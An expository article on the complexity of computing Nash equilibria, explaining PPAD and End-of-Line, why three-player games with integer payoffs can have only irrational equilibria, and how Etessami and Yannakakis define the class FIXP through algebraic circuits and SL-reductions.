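# The complexity class FIXP, and whether irrational equilibria require it rather than PPAD

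## What is a Nash equilibrium, and what does PPAD say about finding one?

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided the players may randomise. His proof does not give a fast way to find one, and computer scientists have since studied how hard the search is by sorting problems into complexity classes, which group problems that take comparable resources to solve. PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991, contains problems whose answers are finite strings of bits. FIXP, which Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 2007, contains problems whose answers are exact real numbers, which may be irrational. Some games with three or more players have only irrational equilibria, even when every payoff is a whole number. Whether that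 takes the search beyond PPAD depends on whether one wants an exact equilibrium, a point close to one, or strategies from which no player can gain much by deviating alone.

### Games and equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite list of *pure strategies*. Its *payoff table* lists what each player receives for every combination of pure strategies. If there are k players with m pure strategies each, the table has m^k cells, each holding k numbers. Complexity theorists usually take these numbers to be rational and write each one as a numerator and a denominator in binary, so that a computer can read the game as a finite string.

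The stag hunt, which Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, uses as an example, has two players with two pure strategies each. Two hunters go after either a stag or a hare. It takes both of them to catch a stag, which is worth 8 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, and a hare is worth 1. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Stag | Hare |
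|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 8, 8 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to the hare gets a payoff of 1 instead of 8. If both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to the stag gets 0 instead of 1. Both situations are therefore Nash equilibria.

There is a third, but it needs randomness. A *mixed strategy* gives a probability to each of a player's pure strategies, and its *support* is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. To get a player's *expected payoff*, multiply each of that player's payoffs in the table by the probability that play lands in its cell, and add up. The players randomise independently, so the probability of a cell is a product with one factor per player:

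U_i(x) = Σ u_i(s₁, …, s_k) · x₁(s₁) · x₂(s₂) ⋯ x_k(s_k)

The sum runs over all cells, u_i is player i's payoff in the cell, and x_j(s_j) is the probability that player j plays s_j.

Suppose the column player hunts the stag with probability q. The row player then expects 8q from the stag and 1 from the hare, so the stag is strictly better when q is above 1/8 and the hare is strictly better when q is below 1/8. The row player is willing to mix only when the two payoffs are equal, at q = 1/8. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player, and in the third equilibrium both hunters choose the stag with probability 1/8 and the hare with probability 7/8. In general, a profile of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that each player plays with positive probability earns that player the highest expected payoff of any pure strategy, given what the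 others do.

Some games have only mixed equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, at least one player would do better by switching, whatever pair of moves they choose. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

An *ε-equilibrium* is a looser notion in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If both hunters choose the stag with probability 0.13 instead of 0.125, choosing the stag earns 1.04, choosing the hare earns 1, and the mixture earns about 1.005. A hunter could gain about 0.035 by always choosing the stag, so the profile is a 0.035-equilibrium.

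### Nash's proof

Nash used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that equilibria exist. The theorem is that every continuous function F from a closed, bounded, convex set (such as a disc or a cube) to itself has a *fixed point*, a point x with F(x) = x. The set of all mixed-strategy profiles of a finite game is closed, bounded and convex, so the proof only needs a continuous function from this set to itself whose fixed points are the equilibria.

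Nash's function nudges every player toward whatever would currently pay better. For each pure strategy j of a player, let g_j be the amount that the player would gain by switching to j while everyone else stays put, or zero if the switch would not help. The function replaces the probability x_j by

(x_j + g_j) / (1 + sum of the player's gains).

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If both hunters in the stag hunt choose each option with probability 0.5, hunting the stag earns 4 on average, hunting the hare earns 1, and the mixture earns 2.5. The stag therefore has a gain of 1.5 and the hare a gain of zero, so the function raises the probability of the stag from 0.5 to (0.5 + 1.5)/2.5 = 0.8. At the mixed equilibrium, where each hunter chooses the stag with probability 1/8, all gains are zero and the function leaves the probabilities unchanged.

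Every fixed point of the function is an equilibrium. A player's current payoff is an average over the pure strategies in the support, so at least one of them earns no more than the average and has a gain of zero. The function divides that strategy's probability by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains. At a fixed point the probability does not change, so the sum must be zero, and the player cannot gain by switching to any other strategy.

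Nash's proof does not show how to locate the fixed point. Yannakakis (2008) points out in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* that, for Brouwer functions in general, applying the function repeatedly from some starting point need not converge. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) ask whether there is a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium and whether the existence proof needs Brouwer's theorem, two questions that Nash's proof left open.

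### Search problems that always have an answer

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The best-known complexity classes are about yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists, such a tour is the proof. coNP contains the questions where every "no" has a short proof of this kind. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P lies inside NP and NP lies inside PSPACE, but nobody has proved that any two of these three classes differ. Whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026, as The News International's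 *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reported.

Finding an equilibrium is a *search problem*: each input has a set of acceptable answers, and the task is to produce any one of them. It is also *total*, which means that the set is never empty. That makes the yes-or-no classes a poor fit. "Does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is a trivial question, since a program that prints "yes" and stops is always right. (Add a condition, such as a guaranteed level of payoff for one of the players, and the question becomes NP-complete, in other words as hard as anything in NP. But that is a different problem.)

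A *reduction* from search problem X to search problem Y consists of two polynomial-time procedures. One turns any instance of X into an instance of Y, and the other turns any solution of the Y-instance back into a solution of the X-instance. A fast algorithm for Y would then give a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

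TFNP is the class of total search problems whose solutions are short and can be checked in polynomial time. Factoring integers belongs to it. A shortest tour through a set of cities always exists, but finding one is probably not in TFNP, because no one knows an efficient way to check that a tour is the shortest.

A problem in TFNP is very unlikely to be NP-hard, by a simple argument of Nimrod Megiddo's that Goldberg retells. Suppose a reduction turned every logical formula into a two-player game, and every equilibrium of that game into a verdict on whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. If no assignment did, any equilibrium of the game would be a short proof of that, because we could check the equilibrium and then use the reduction to get the verdict. Short proofs of this kind would make NP equal to coNP, which complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as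 P = NP. So if finding equilibria is hard, we need a class other than NP to describe its difficulty.

### PPAD and End-of-Line

Papadimitriou proposed classifying total problems by the reason a solution exists. For PPAD, the reason comes from directed graphs in which every node has at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge. Such a graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated nodes. Every path has two ends, so if one end is known, another must exist.

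If the graph came as a list of nodes, finding another end would be easy. The *End-of-Line* problem makes the graph exponentially large and describes it by two small Boolean circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor. The nodes are all strings of n bits. Each circuit takes a node and outputs a node, and there is an edge from x to y exactly when S(x) = y and P(y) = x, for x different from y. The all-zeros string has no predecessor: P(00…0) = 00…0, while S(00…0) is something else. The task is to find a string x such that

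P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 00…0.

The first condition holds when x has no outgoing edge, even though an edge leads into it or a circuit names a successor for it. The second holds when x starts a path other than the known one. An edge counts only if both circuits agree on it, so a solution is guaranteed to exist for any choice of circuits.

With n = 3 the graph has eight nodes and might look like this:

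```
000 → 001 → 011 → 010        110 → 111        100        101
```

| x | P(x) | S(x) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 001 | the known end |
| 001 | 000 | 011 | |
| 011 | 001 | 010 | |
| 010 | 011 | 010 | solution |
| 110 | 110 | 111 | solution |
| 111 | 110 | 111 | solution |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | isolated |
| 101 | 101 | 101 | isolated |

The two obvious ways to find a solution are to try every string or to follow the path from 00…0 until it stops. Both can take exponential time, and with n = 300 there are about 2 × 10^90 nodes.

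PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph", is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. It lies between the search versions of P and NP, inside TFNP. Any end other than the known one solves End-of-Line, whereas homotopy methods follow one particular path to its end. Goldberg surveys proofs that computing the specific equilibria these methods find is PSPACE-complete.

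### Why equilibrium problems are PPAD-complete

For two-player games, Lemke and Howson published an algorithm in 1964 that follows a path to an equilibrium. It labels each pair of mixed strategies with every pure strategy, of either player, that has probability zero or is a best response to the opponent. A pair with all the labels is a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the 50–50 pair lacks the label "hare" for both hunters, since each plays the hare half the time and it is not a best response. The pair in which each hunter plays the stag with probability 1/8 has all four labels. The algorithm starts from an artificial point and moves among points that have every label except possibly one. From each of them there is at most one move forward and one move back (after a small perturbation of the payoffs if necessary), so the walk never returns to a point and can stop only at an equilibrium.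 The walk can take exponentially many steps, but the algorithm still places the problem in PPAD, because two-player games with rational payoffs have rational equilibria that are short to write down.

With more players a different walk leads to ε-equilibria. As Etessami, in *The Computational Complexity of Games, Equilibria, and Fixed Points*, notes, finding an ε-equilibrium is equivalent, up to polynomial time, to finding a point that Nash's function moves by less than ε. Herbert Scarf showed in 1967 how to find such points for any Brouwer function. In two dimensions, cut a triangle into tiny triangles and colour each corner 0, 1 or 2 according to the direction in which the function moves it. Call an edge between a 0 and a 1 a door. A tiny triangle with all three colours has exactly one door, and every other tiny triangle has two or none. One can arrange the border so that a single door leads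 in from outside. Go in through it and keep walking. Each triangle on the way either has another door to leave by, or it has all three colours and the walk is over. The function pushes the corners of this last triangle in conflicting directions, and if the triangle is small enough, continuity means that the function hardly moves any point in it. (Such a point need not lie anywhere near a true fixed point.)

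These walks show that equilibrium problems are no harder than End-of-Line. The converse came when Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) announced, in *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium*, that finding an equilibrium with exponentially small error is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Their proof and its successors start from an arbitrary End-of-Line graph and draw its paths as a thin coloured strip through a finely divided cube. They then turn the colouring into a continuous function, computed by a circuit of simple arithmetic gates, and turn the circuit into a game. The players' probabilities represent the numbers at the gates, and the equilibrium conditions force each gate to have the correct output.

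Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, soon brought the number of players down to three. Chen and Deng then proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. There had been decent reasons to expect otherwise, since two-player games have rational equilibria and a key colouring step in the earlier proofs fails for them. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) showed that finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete, even when ε is only as small as 1/n^c, for any constant c > 0, where n measures the size of the game. This also settles the question about Brouwer's theorem, at least in computational terms, because a fast method for finding two-player equilibria would give a fast method for finding approximate Brouwer fixed points.

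### How good is the evidence that PPAD is hard?

PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD is easy, but PPAD could be easy even if P and NP differ. Goldberg also concedes that there were only a handful of PPAD-complete problems in 2011, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. The main argument that PPAD is hard is that End-of-Line allows arbitrary circuits, which nobody has a general method for analysing.

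Cryptography has since provided a better argument that PPAD is hard. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of results that build hard PPAD instances by laying out a long computation along a line, with no apparent shortcut to its end. One such construction assumes a subexponential version of the standard belief that noisy linear equations are hard to solve ("learning with errors"). Another, from 2026, assumes only that short integer solutions to certain linear systems are hard to find. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would refute all of these assumptions.

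No one has found such an algorithm. In June 2026, *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) still described PPAD as a class of problems without a known efficient algorithm. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had generated a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). That hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes exponential time. Lower bounds for equilibria often rest on an analogous hypothesis for End-of-Line. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result would not directly contradict the End-of-Line hypothesis, because the reported 3-SAT algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent and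 the End-of-Line hypothesis already allowed for such savings.

Coarse approximation is somewhat easier. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with N pure strategies per player in time N^O(log N/ε²). For constant ε, this is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that this is essentially the best possible, assuming the hypothesis about End-of-Line and a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD. OpenAI has reported a proof of PCP for PPAD, but *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) keeps it as an assumption until human experts have verified the proof.

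### Finite answers and irrational numbers

Every solution to a problem in PPAD is a finite string that a computer can check. For End-of-Line, the string has n bits, and checking it means running the two circuits a few times. A two-player equilibrium is a list of fractions, and checking it means comparing expected payoffs. An ε-equilibrium of a ten-player game is also a list of fractions. But an exact equilibrium of a three-player game may have irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions, so the search problem may have no answer of the kind PPAD requires. Yannakakis gives this as one reason the exact problem for three or more players cannot simply be placed in PPAD with the two-player problem.

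"Irrational payoffs" can mean three things here. A game with a rational payoff table may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, and the expected payoffs at those equilibria can also be irrational. The payoff table may itself contain irrational entries, such as √2. Or the payoffs may be given by a formula that takes roots of the players' probabilities, rather than by a table.

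## How can whole-number payoffs lead to irrational equilibria?

A game with whole-number payoffs can have only irrational equilibria if it has three or more players, but a two-player game always has a rational one. In a two-player game, the expected payoff of a pure strategy is a sum of payoffs, each multiplied by one of the opponent's probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are linear. With three players, each payoff is multiplied by a product of the other two players' probabilities, so the conditions become polynomial. Linear equations with rational coefficients have a rational solution if they have any solution, but a polynomial equation such as 2x² = 1 may have only irrational solutions.

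### Two players

Suppose we already know the support of each player's strategy in some equilibrium. Let a_ij be the row player's payoff in row i and column j, let q_j be the probability that the column player plays column j, and let v be the row player's expected payoff. The row player has no reason to deviate if

Σ_j a_ij q_j = v for every row i in the row player's support,

Σ_j a_ij q_j ≤ v for every other row i.

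The q_j must also be non-negative, add up to 1, and equal zero outside the column player's support. The column player's payoffs give the same kind of conditions on the row player's probabilities, and none of the conditions contains a product of unknowns.

The solutions of such a system form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and corners. At a corner, enough of the conditions hold with equality to determine every unknown. Solving these linear equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the corners have rational coordinates. Nash's theorem guarantees that the system has a solution for at least one pair of supports. Every two-player game with rational payoffs therefore has a rational equilibrium.

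The fractions are also short, because a solvable linear program has a solution whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) use this standard fact in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, and point out that once the supports are known, finding the equilibrium takes only polynomial time. Finding the supports is the hard part, because if each player has 50 pure strategies, there are about 10^30 pairs of supports to try.

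A two-player game can also have irrational equilibria. If every payoff is zero, any pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium, including one in which a player uses a strategy with probability √½. But according to *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017), this happens only when the game has infinitely many equilibria, at least one of which is rational.

### Three players

Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, give a small example in which there is no rational equilibrium to fall back on. Each of three players chooses A or B, and every payoff is 0, 1 or 2:

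- Player 1 gets 1 for playing A if player 2 plays A and player 3 plays B, and gets 1 for playing B if player 2 plays B.
- Player 2 gets 1 for playing A if both others play B, and gets 1 for playing B if player 3 plays A.
- Player 3 gets 2 for playing A if both others play A, and gets 1 for playing B unless both others play A.

All other payoffs are zero. If x, y and z are the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 play A, the expected payoffs are:

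| | Playing A | Playing B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | y(1 − z) | 1 − y |
| Player 2 | (1 − x)(1 − z) | z |
| Player 3 | 2xy | 1 − xy |

A player who mixes must be indifferent between A and B. For player 3 this means 3xy = 1, and for player 1 it means y(2 − z) = 1, so x = (2 − z)/3. Putting this into player 2's condition gives (1 + z)(1 − z)/3 = z, or

z² + 3z − 1 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is z = (√13 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.303. The other two probabilities are x ≈ 0.566 and y ≈ 0.589, which are also irrational. Player 1's expected payoff is 1 − y ≈ 0.411, so an equilibrium payoff can be irrational too.

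Orzech and Rinard also rule out, case by case, any rational equilibrium in which some player does not mix. For instance, if player 1 always plays B, player 3 does better with B. Player 2 then does better with A, and player 1 would want to switch to A.

Irrational equilibria have been known since the start of the theory. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, worked out a simplified three-player poker game in which each hand is a single card, either high or low. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10 ≈ 0.308. Bilò and Mavronicolas (2019), in *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*, construct a three-player game whose payoffs are all 0 or 1 and whose only equilibrium is irrational. They use it to show that deciding whether a three-player game with such payoffs has any rational equilibrium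 is NP-hard. The question is trivial for two players, because a two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has a rational equilibrium.

### A game for any polynomial

In the game with √13, eliminating two unknowns gave us a quadratic equation. In *On equilibria in finite games* (1979), Bubelis showed how to start from a polynomial and build a game from it. Etessami and Yannakakis use the version here as a building block for simulating circuits.

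Take a polynomial f(x) = c₀x^m + c₁x^(m−1) + … + c_m with rational coefficients. Suppose that f(0) ≤ 0, that f(1) ≥ 0, and that f has exactly one root α in the interval from 0 to 1. Player 1 chooses 0 or 1. Players 2 and 3 each choose a number from 0 to m. The payoffs are as follows:

- Player 1 gets nothing for choosing 0. For choosing 1, player 1 gets the coefficient c_j, where j is player 2's number.
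- Player 2 gets 1 for choosing the same number as player 3, and otherwise nothing.
- Player 3 gets 1 for choosing the number after player 2's, where 0 comes after m. Player 3 also loses 1 for matching player 2's number if player 1 chose 0, and loses 1 for choosing the number 0 if player 1 chose 1.

In every equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0 with probability α. The two-step proof uses p for the probability that player 1 chooses 0 and q_j for the probability that player 2 chooses j.

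The first step is to show that player 2's probabilities form a geometric progression, with each number p times as likely as the next:

q_j = p^(m−j) / (1 + p + … + p^m).

Player 3's expected payoff is q_(k−1) − p·q_k from choosing a number k ≥ 1, and q_m − p·q_0 − (1 − p) from choosing 0. These m + 1 payoffs add up to zero. If they are all zero, then q_(k−1) = p·q_k for every k from 1 to m, which is the progression we want.

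Suppose instead that player 2's probabilities differ from the progression. Then player 3's payoffs are not all zero, and since they add up to zero, the best of them is positive. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so some of player 2's are higher than in the progression and some are lower. Going round the numbers in a circle, we therefore reach a number k whose probability is too high just after one whose probability is not. Player 3's payoff from k is then at most zero, its value under the progression. Since the best payoff is positive, player 3 never chooses k. Player 2 then gains nothing by choosing k, but could gain something by choosing a number that player 3 does use, so player 2 never chooses k either. This contradicts k's probability being too high.

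The second step brings in player 1, whose expected payoff from choosing 1 is

c₀q₀ + c₁q₁ + … + c_m q_m = f(p) / (1 + p + … + p^m).

Choosing 0 gives player 1 a payoff of 0. If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, player 1 must be indifferent, so f(p) = 0. If p = 0, player 1 always chooses 1, which is optimal only if f(0) ≥ 0. We assumed f(0) ≤ 0, so f(0) = 0. If p = 1, the same reasoning gives f(1) = 0. In every case p is a root of f, and α is the only root in [0, 1].

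Player 1's payoff is linear in player 2's probabilities, as in any game. The powers of p appear because player 2's probabilities depend on p, through player 3's incentives. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, player 2 uses every number and must be indifferent among them, so player 3 chooses each with probability 1/(m + 1). The equilibrium is then unique and *fully mixed*, meaning every player uses every pure strategy. Knowing the supports still leaves the equation f(p) = 0 to solve.

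### A game with √½ in its equilibrium

Let f(x) = 2x² − 1. Then f(0) = −1, f(1) = 1, and the only root between 0 and 1 is √½ ≈ 0.7071. The coefficients are 2, 0 and −1. Players 2 and 3 have three strategies each. In the tables below, player 2 chooses the row and player 3 the column, and each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

If player 1 chooses 0:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
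| **0** | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **1** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |

If player 1 chooses 1:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2, 1, −1 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| **1** | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |

(Adding 1 to every payoff would remove the negative numbers without changing the equilibria.)

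In the equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0 with probability √½. Player 2's probabilities are in the ratio ½ : √½ : 1, which makes them (3 − √2)/7, (3√2 − 2)/7 and (6 − 2√2)/7, or about 0.2265, 0.3204 and 0.4531. Player 3 chooses each number with probability 1/3. No player can gain by deviating:

- Player 1 gets 0 from choosing 0, and 2(0.2265) − 0.4531 = 0 from choosing 1, up to rounding.
- Player 2 matches player 3 with probability 1/3, whatever number player 2 chooses.
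- Player 3 gets 0.4531 − 0.7071(0.2265) − 0.2929 = 0 from the number 0, 0.2265 − 0.7071(0.3204) = 0 from the number 1, and 0.3204 − 0.7071(0.4531) = 0 from the number 2, again up to rounding.

The expected payoffs are 0, 1/3 and 0, so here the probabilities are irrational but the equilibrium payoffs are not.

A fraction close to √½ does not give an equilibrium. If p were 0.7 and player 2 kept to the progression, choosing 1 would earn player 1 about −0.009, so player 1 would switch to always choosing 0. If p were 0.71, choosing 1 would earn about 0.004, so player 1 would switch to always choosing 1.

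### Which numbers and sets can occur?

Although f must have only one root between 0 and 1, the construction can encode any real root β of a polynomial g with rational coefficients. We remove repeated factors from g, choose rational numbers a < b so that β is the only root between them, and set f(x) = g(a + (b − a)x), reversing the sign if necessary. The game for f then has an equilibrium probability α with β = a + (b − a)α. In Etessami and Yannakakis's statement of Bubelis's theorem, any real root of any polynomial in one variable can arise, after scaling, as a probability in an equilibrium of a three-player game. It can also arise as a player's payoff.

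Such roots are called algebraic numbers. Every game with a rational payoff table has an equilibrium in which all the probabilities are algebraic, so a game can force a player to use a probability of √½ but not 1/π. This is because the equilibria are the solutions of a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, and any such system that has a real solution also has an algebraic one.

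Algebraic numbers can still be awkward to write down. Orzech and Rinard prove that three-player games with two strategies each always have an equilibrium that needs nothing beyond square roots. They also construct a four-player game, with two strategies each and payoffs 0, 1 and 2, where no formula using roots of any order gives the equilibrium probabilities. One of these, about 0.320, is a root of

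5z⁶ − 44z⁵ + 143z⁴ − 163z³ + 85z² − 21z + 2.

With more strategies, three players are enough to produce equilibrium probabilities that cannot be expressed in radicals. The polynomial x⁵ + x⁴ − 1 has a single root between 0 and 1, about 0.857. Its reciprocal is a root of x⁵ − x − 1, a standard example of a polynomial that cannot be solved in radicals. Bubelis's construction turns x⁵ + x⁴ − 1 into a game in which players 2 and 3 have six strategies each. Player 3's probabilities are all 1/6, however, whereas none of the probabilities in the four-player game can be expressed in radicals.

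The set of equilibria of a two-player game is a finite union of polytopes. For three players, Datta proves in *Universality Of Nash Equilibria* that every real algebraic variety is isomorphic to the set of fully mixed equilibria of some game. A *real algebraic variety* is the set of real solutions of a system of polynomial equations, such as a circle or a sphere. "Isomorphic" here means that the two sets correspond point by point, continuously in both directions and in a way that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, except that one set may have extra free dimensions.

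Orzech and Rinard point out that this notion of isomorphism does not preserve the numbers, since a single irrational point is isomorphic to a single rational one. But for a polynomial in one unknown, Datta also proves that the roots between 0 and 1 are exactly player 1's probabilities in the fully mixed equilibria.

Datta's proof uses Horner's rule to evaluate polynomials. The rule rewrites ax² + bx + c as (ax + b)x + c, so that each step needs one multiplication and one addition. Player 1's probabilities represent the unknowns, player 2's represent the intermediate results, and player 3's indifference conditions link each result to the next.

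Etessami and Yannakakis explain why this construction does not efficiently reduce solving polynomial systems to finding equilibria. The number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. For 20 equations of degree 2 in each of 20 unknowns, Datta's general bound gives player 3 about 70 billion strategies. The game will also usually have equilibria that are not fully mixed. These need not correspond to solutions of the system, and an algorithm that finds *some* equilibrium may return one of them. For example, the equation x² + 1 = 0 has no real solution, but the game built from it still has an equilibrium, as every game does.

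In *Semi-algebraic sets and equilibria of binary games*, Vigeral and Viossat (2016) start from any non-empty, closed and bounded set that polynomial equations and inequalities define inside a cube. They build a game, with two strategies per player, in which the first few players' equilibrium probabilities form exactly that set. They choose a point of the set in advance and write it into the payoffs, so that the players move to this point whenever they are outside the set. Anyone who wanted to use the game to find a point of the set would therefore need to have one already. Bubelis's game doesn't need a point chosen in advance, because a polynomial with f(0) ≤ 0 and f(1) ≥ 0 must have a root in between.

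### What can it mean to compute an irrational equilibrium?

A computer can't print all the digits of √½, but it could print a description such as "the root of 2x² − 1 between 0 and 1". These descriptions can become very long. Orzech and Rinard also give a five-player game in which each player has two strategies, and the polynomials for its equilibrium have degree 26 and ten-digit coefficients.

Etessami and Yannakakis therefore consider several kinds of finite information about a solution. One is its first k bits. In binary, √½ begins 0.10110101. Another is how a coordinate compares with a given rational number. For example, √½ is greater than 7/10 because 2(0.7)² = 0.98 is less than 1. A third is a *strong approximation*, a rational point within a chosen distance ε of an exact solution in every coordinate. For √½, 0.7071 is close enough if ε is 0.00001.

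These tasks can differ in difficulty. The first k bits of a probability give an approximation to within 2^(−k), but an approximation need not give even the first bit. If we know only that a probability is within ε of ½, its first bit after the point could be 0 or 1, however small ε is. A finite number of bits may also not be enough to compare a probability with a given number. If a probability is exactly 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, no finite number of its bits will show that it is not slightly smaller.

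When a game has several equilibria, any of them should be acceptable, so a comparison counts as correct if it holds for at least one. Deciding whether *some* equilibrium passes the comparison would be NP-hard, as is deciding whether some equilibrium guarantees a given payoff.

When all of a problem's solutions are short fractions, a good enough approximation to a solution is enough to find it exactly. Two different fractions with denominators of at most N are at least 1/N² apart, so only one of them can be very close to the approximation, and a standard method finds it quickly. This method cannot recover √½, because √½ is irrational, and a better approximation only adds more correct digits.

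## What is FIXP?

FIXP is the class of search problems in which the goal is to find an exact fixed point of a continuous function given as a list of arithmetic steps. Finding an equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete. The class also has three discrete versions, in which the output is finite information about a fixed point instead of the fixed point itself.

### The definition

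Etessami and Yannakakis start from problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can turn every instance into a domain D and an algebraic circuit. The domain is a bounded convex polytope in n dimensions, and the algorithm describes it by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. An *algebraic circuit* is a list of gates g₁, …, g_r, each of which computes one real number:

- The first n gates are the input variables x₁, …, x_n.
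- The next gates are rational constants, with numerator and denominator in binary.
- Each remaining gate applies +, −, ×, ÷, max or min to two earlier gates, or takes the k-th root of one earlier gate.
- The last n gates are the output.

At every point of D, the circuit must produce an output in D without dividing by zero or taking an even root of a negative number. It then computes a function F from D to D. Each kind of gate is continuous wherever it is defined, so F is continuous, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. The solutions of the instance are all the points x with F(x) = x.

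FIXP consists of these problems and every problem that reduces to one of them by an *SL-reduction*, a restricted kind of reduction for problems with real solutions.

Placing a problem in FIXP requires proving the two conditions once, for all its instances. For Nash's function, the proof is short. The function divides only by 1 plus a sum of gains, and it counts a gain as zero when switching would not help, so the divisor is at least 1. Its outputs are again probabilities that add up to 1 for each player.

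### Two functions with irrational fixed points

Let D be the interval [1, 2] and let F(x) = x/2 + 1/x. Six gates are enough:

```
g₁ := x
g₂ := 1
g₃ := 2
g₄ := g₁ ÷ g₃
g₅ := g₂ ÷ g₁
g₆ := g₄ + g₅     (output)
```

The divisor in g₅ is at least 1, and the output lies between √2 and 1.5, so both conditions hold. At a fixed point, x/2 = 1/x, so x² = 2 and x = √2. The domain [0, 2] would break the first condition because g₅ is undefined at 0. On [−2, −1], the same six gates have the fixed point −√2.

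The second example needs no division. Let D be [0, 1] and let F(x) = 1 − x²/2, which a circuit can compute from the constants 1 and ½ using multiplication and subtraction. The output lies between ½ and 1. A fixed point satisfies x² + 2x − 2 = 0, whose only solution in D is x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732.

Both circuits use only rational constants and take no roots. The irrational numbers come from requiring the output to equal the input.

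### The computer is an ordinary one

Although the gates work on real numbers, an algorithm for a FIXP problem runs on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and reads the list of gates as a string. Etessami and Yannakakis compare the circuit to a formula, which is also a finite description of a function but can be much longer.

A circuit with few gates can still take too long to evaluate. If we start from ½ and square 50 times, we get 2^(−2^50), a fraction whose denominator has about 10^15 binary digits. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) points out that a function with a small algebraic circuit is therefore not always computable in polynomial time. Conversely, some functions that a Turing machine computes in polynomial time have no algebraic circuit, because the machine is not limited to arithmetic gates. Work on FIXP normally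 describes functions by circuits, whereas work on PPAD normally uses functions that a Turing machine can evaluate in polynomial time.

In 1989, Blum, Shub and Smale proposed a model of a machine that stores real numbers exactly and does arithmetic on them in single steps. Even this machine cannot in general output an irrational solution, as Batziou, Hansen and Høgh (2021) note in *Strong Approximate Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem*. If it starts from rational numbers, it can produce only rational numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

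### Reductions between problems with real solutions

Real-valued solutions are a problem only in the second half of a reduction from X to Y, which turns a solution of Y back into a solution of X. If the solution of Y is √3 − 1, a Turing machine cannot read it as input, so "polynomial time" has no meaning for this step.

Etessami and Yannakakis therefore allow only a very simple way back. In an SL-reduction (for "separable linear"), each coordinate of the solution to X comes from a single coordinate of the solution to Y:

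x_i = a_i · y_j + b_i.

A polynomial-time algorithm computes the rational numbers a_i and b_i, and which coordinate j to use, from the instance of X alone. For example, finding √3 reduces to finding the fixed point y of 1 − y²/2 on [0, 1], since √3 = y + 1.

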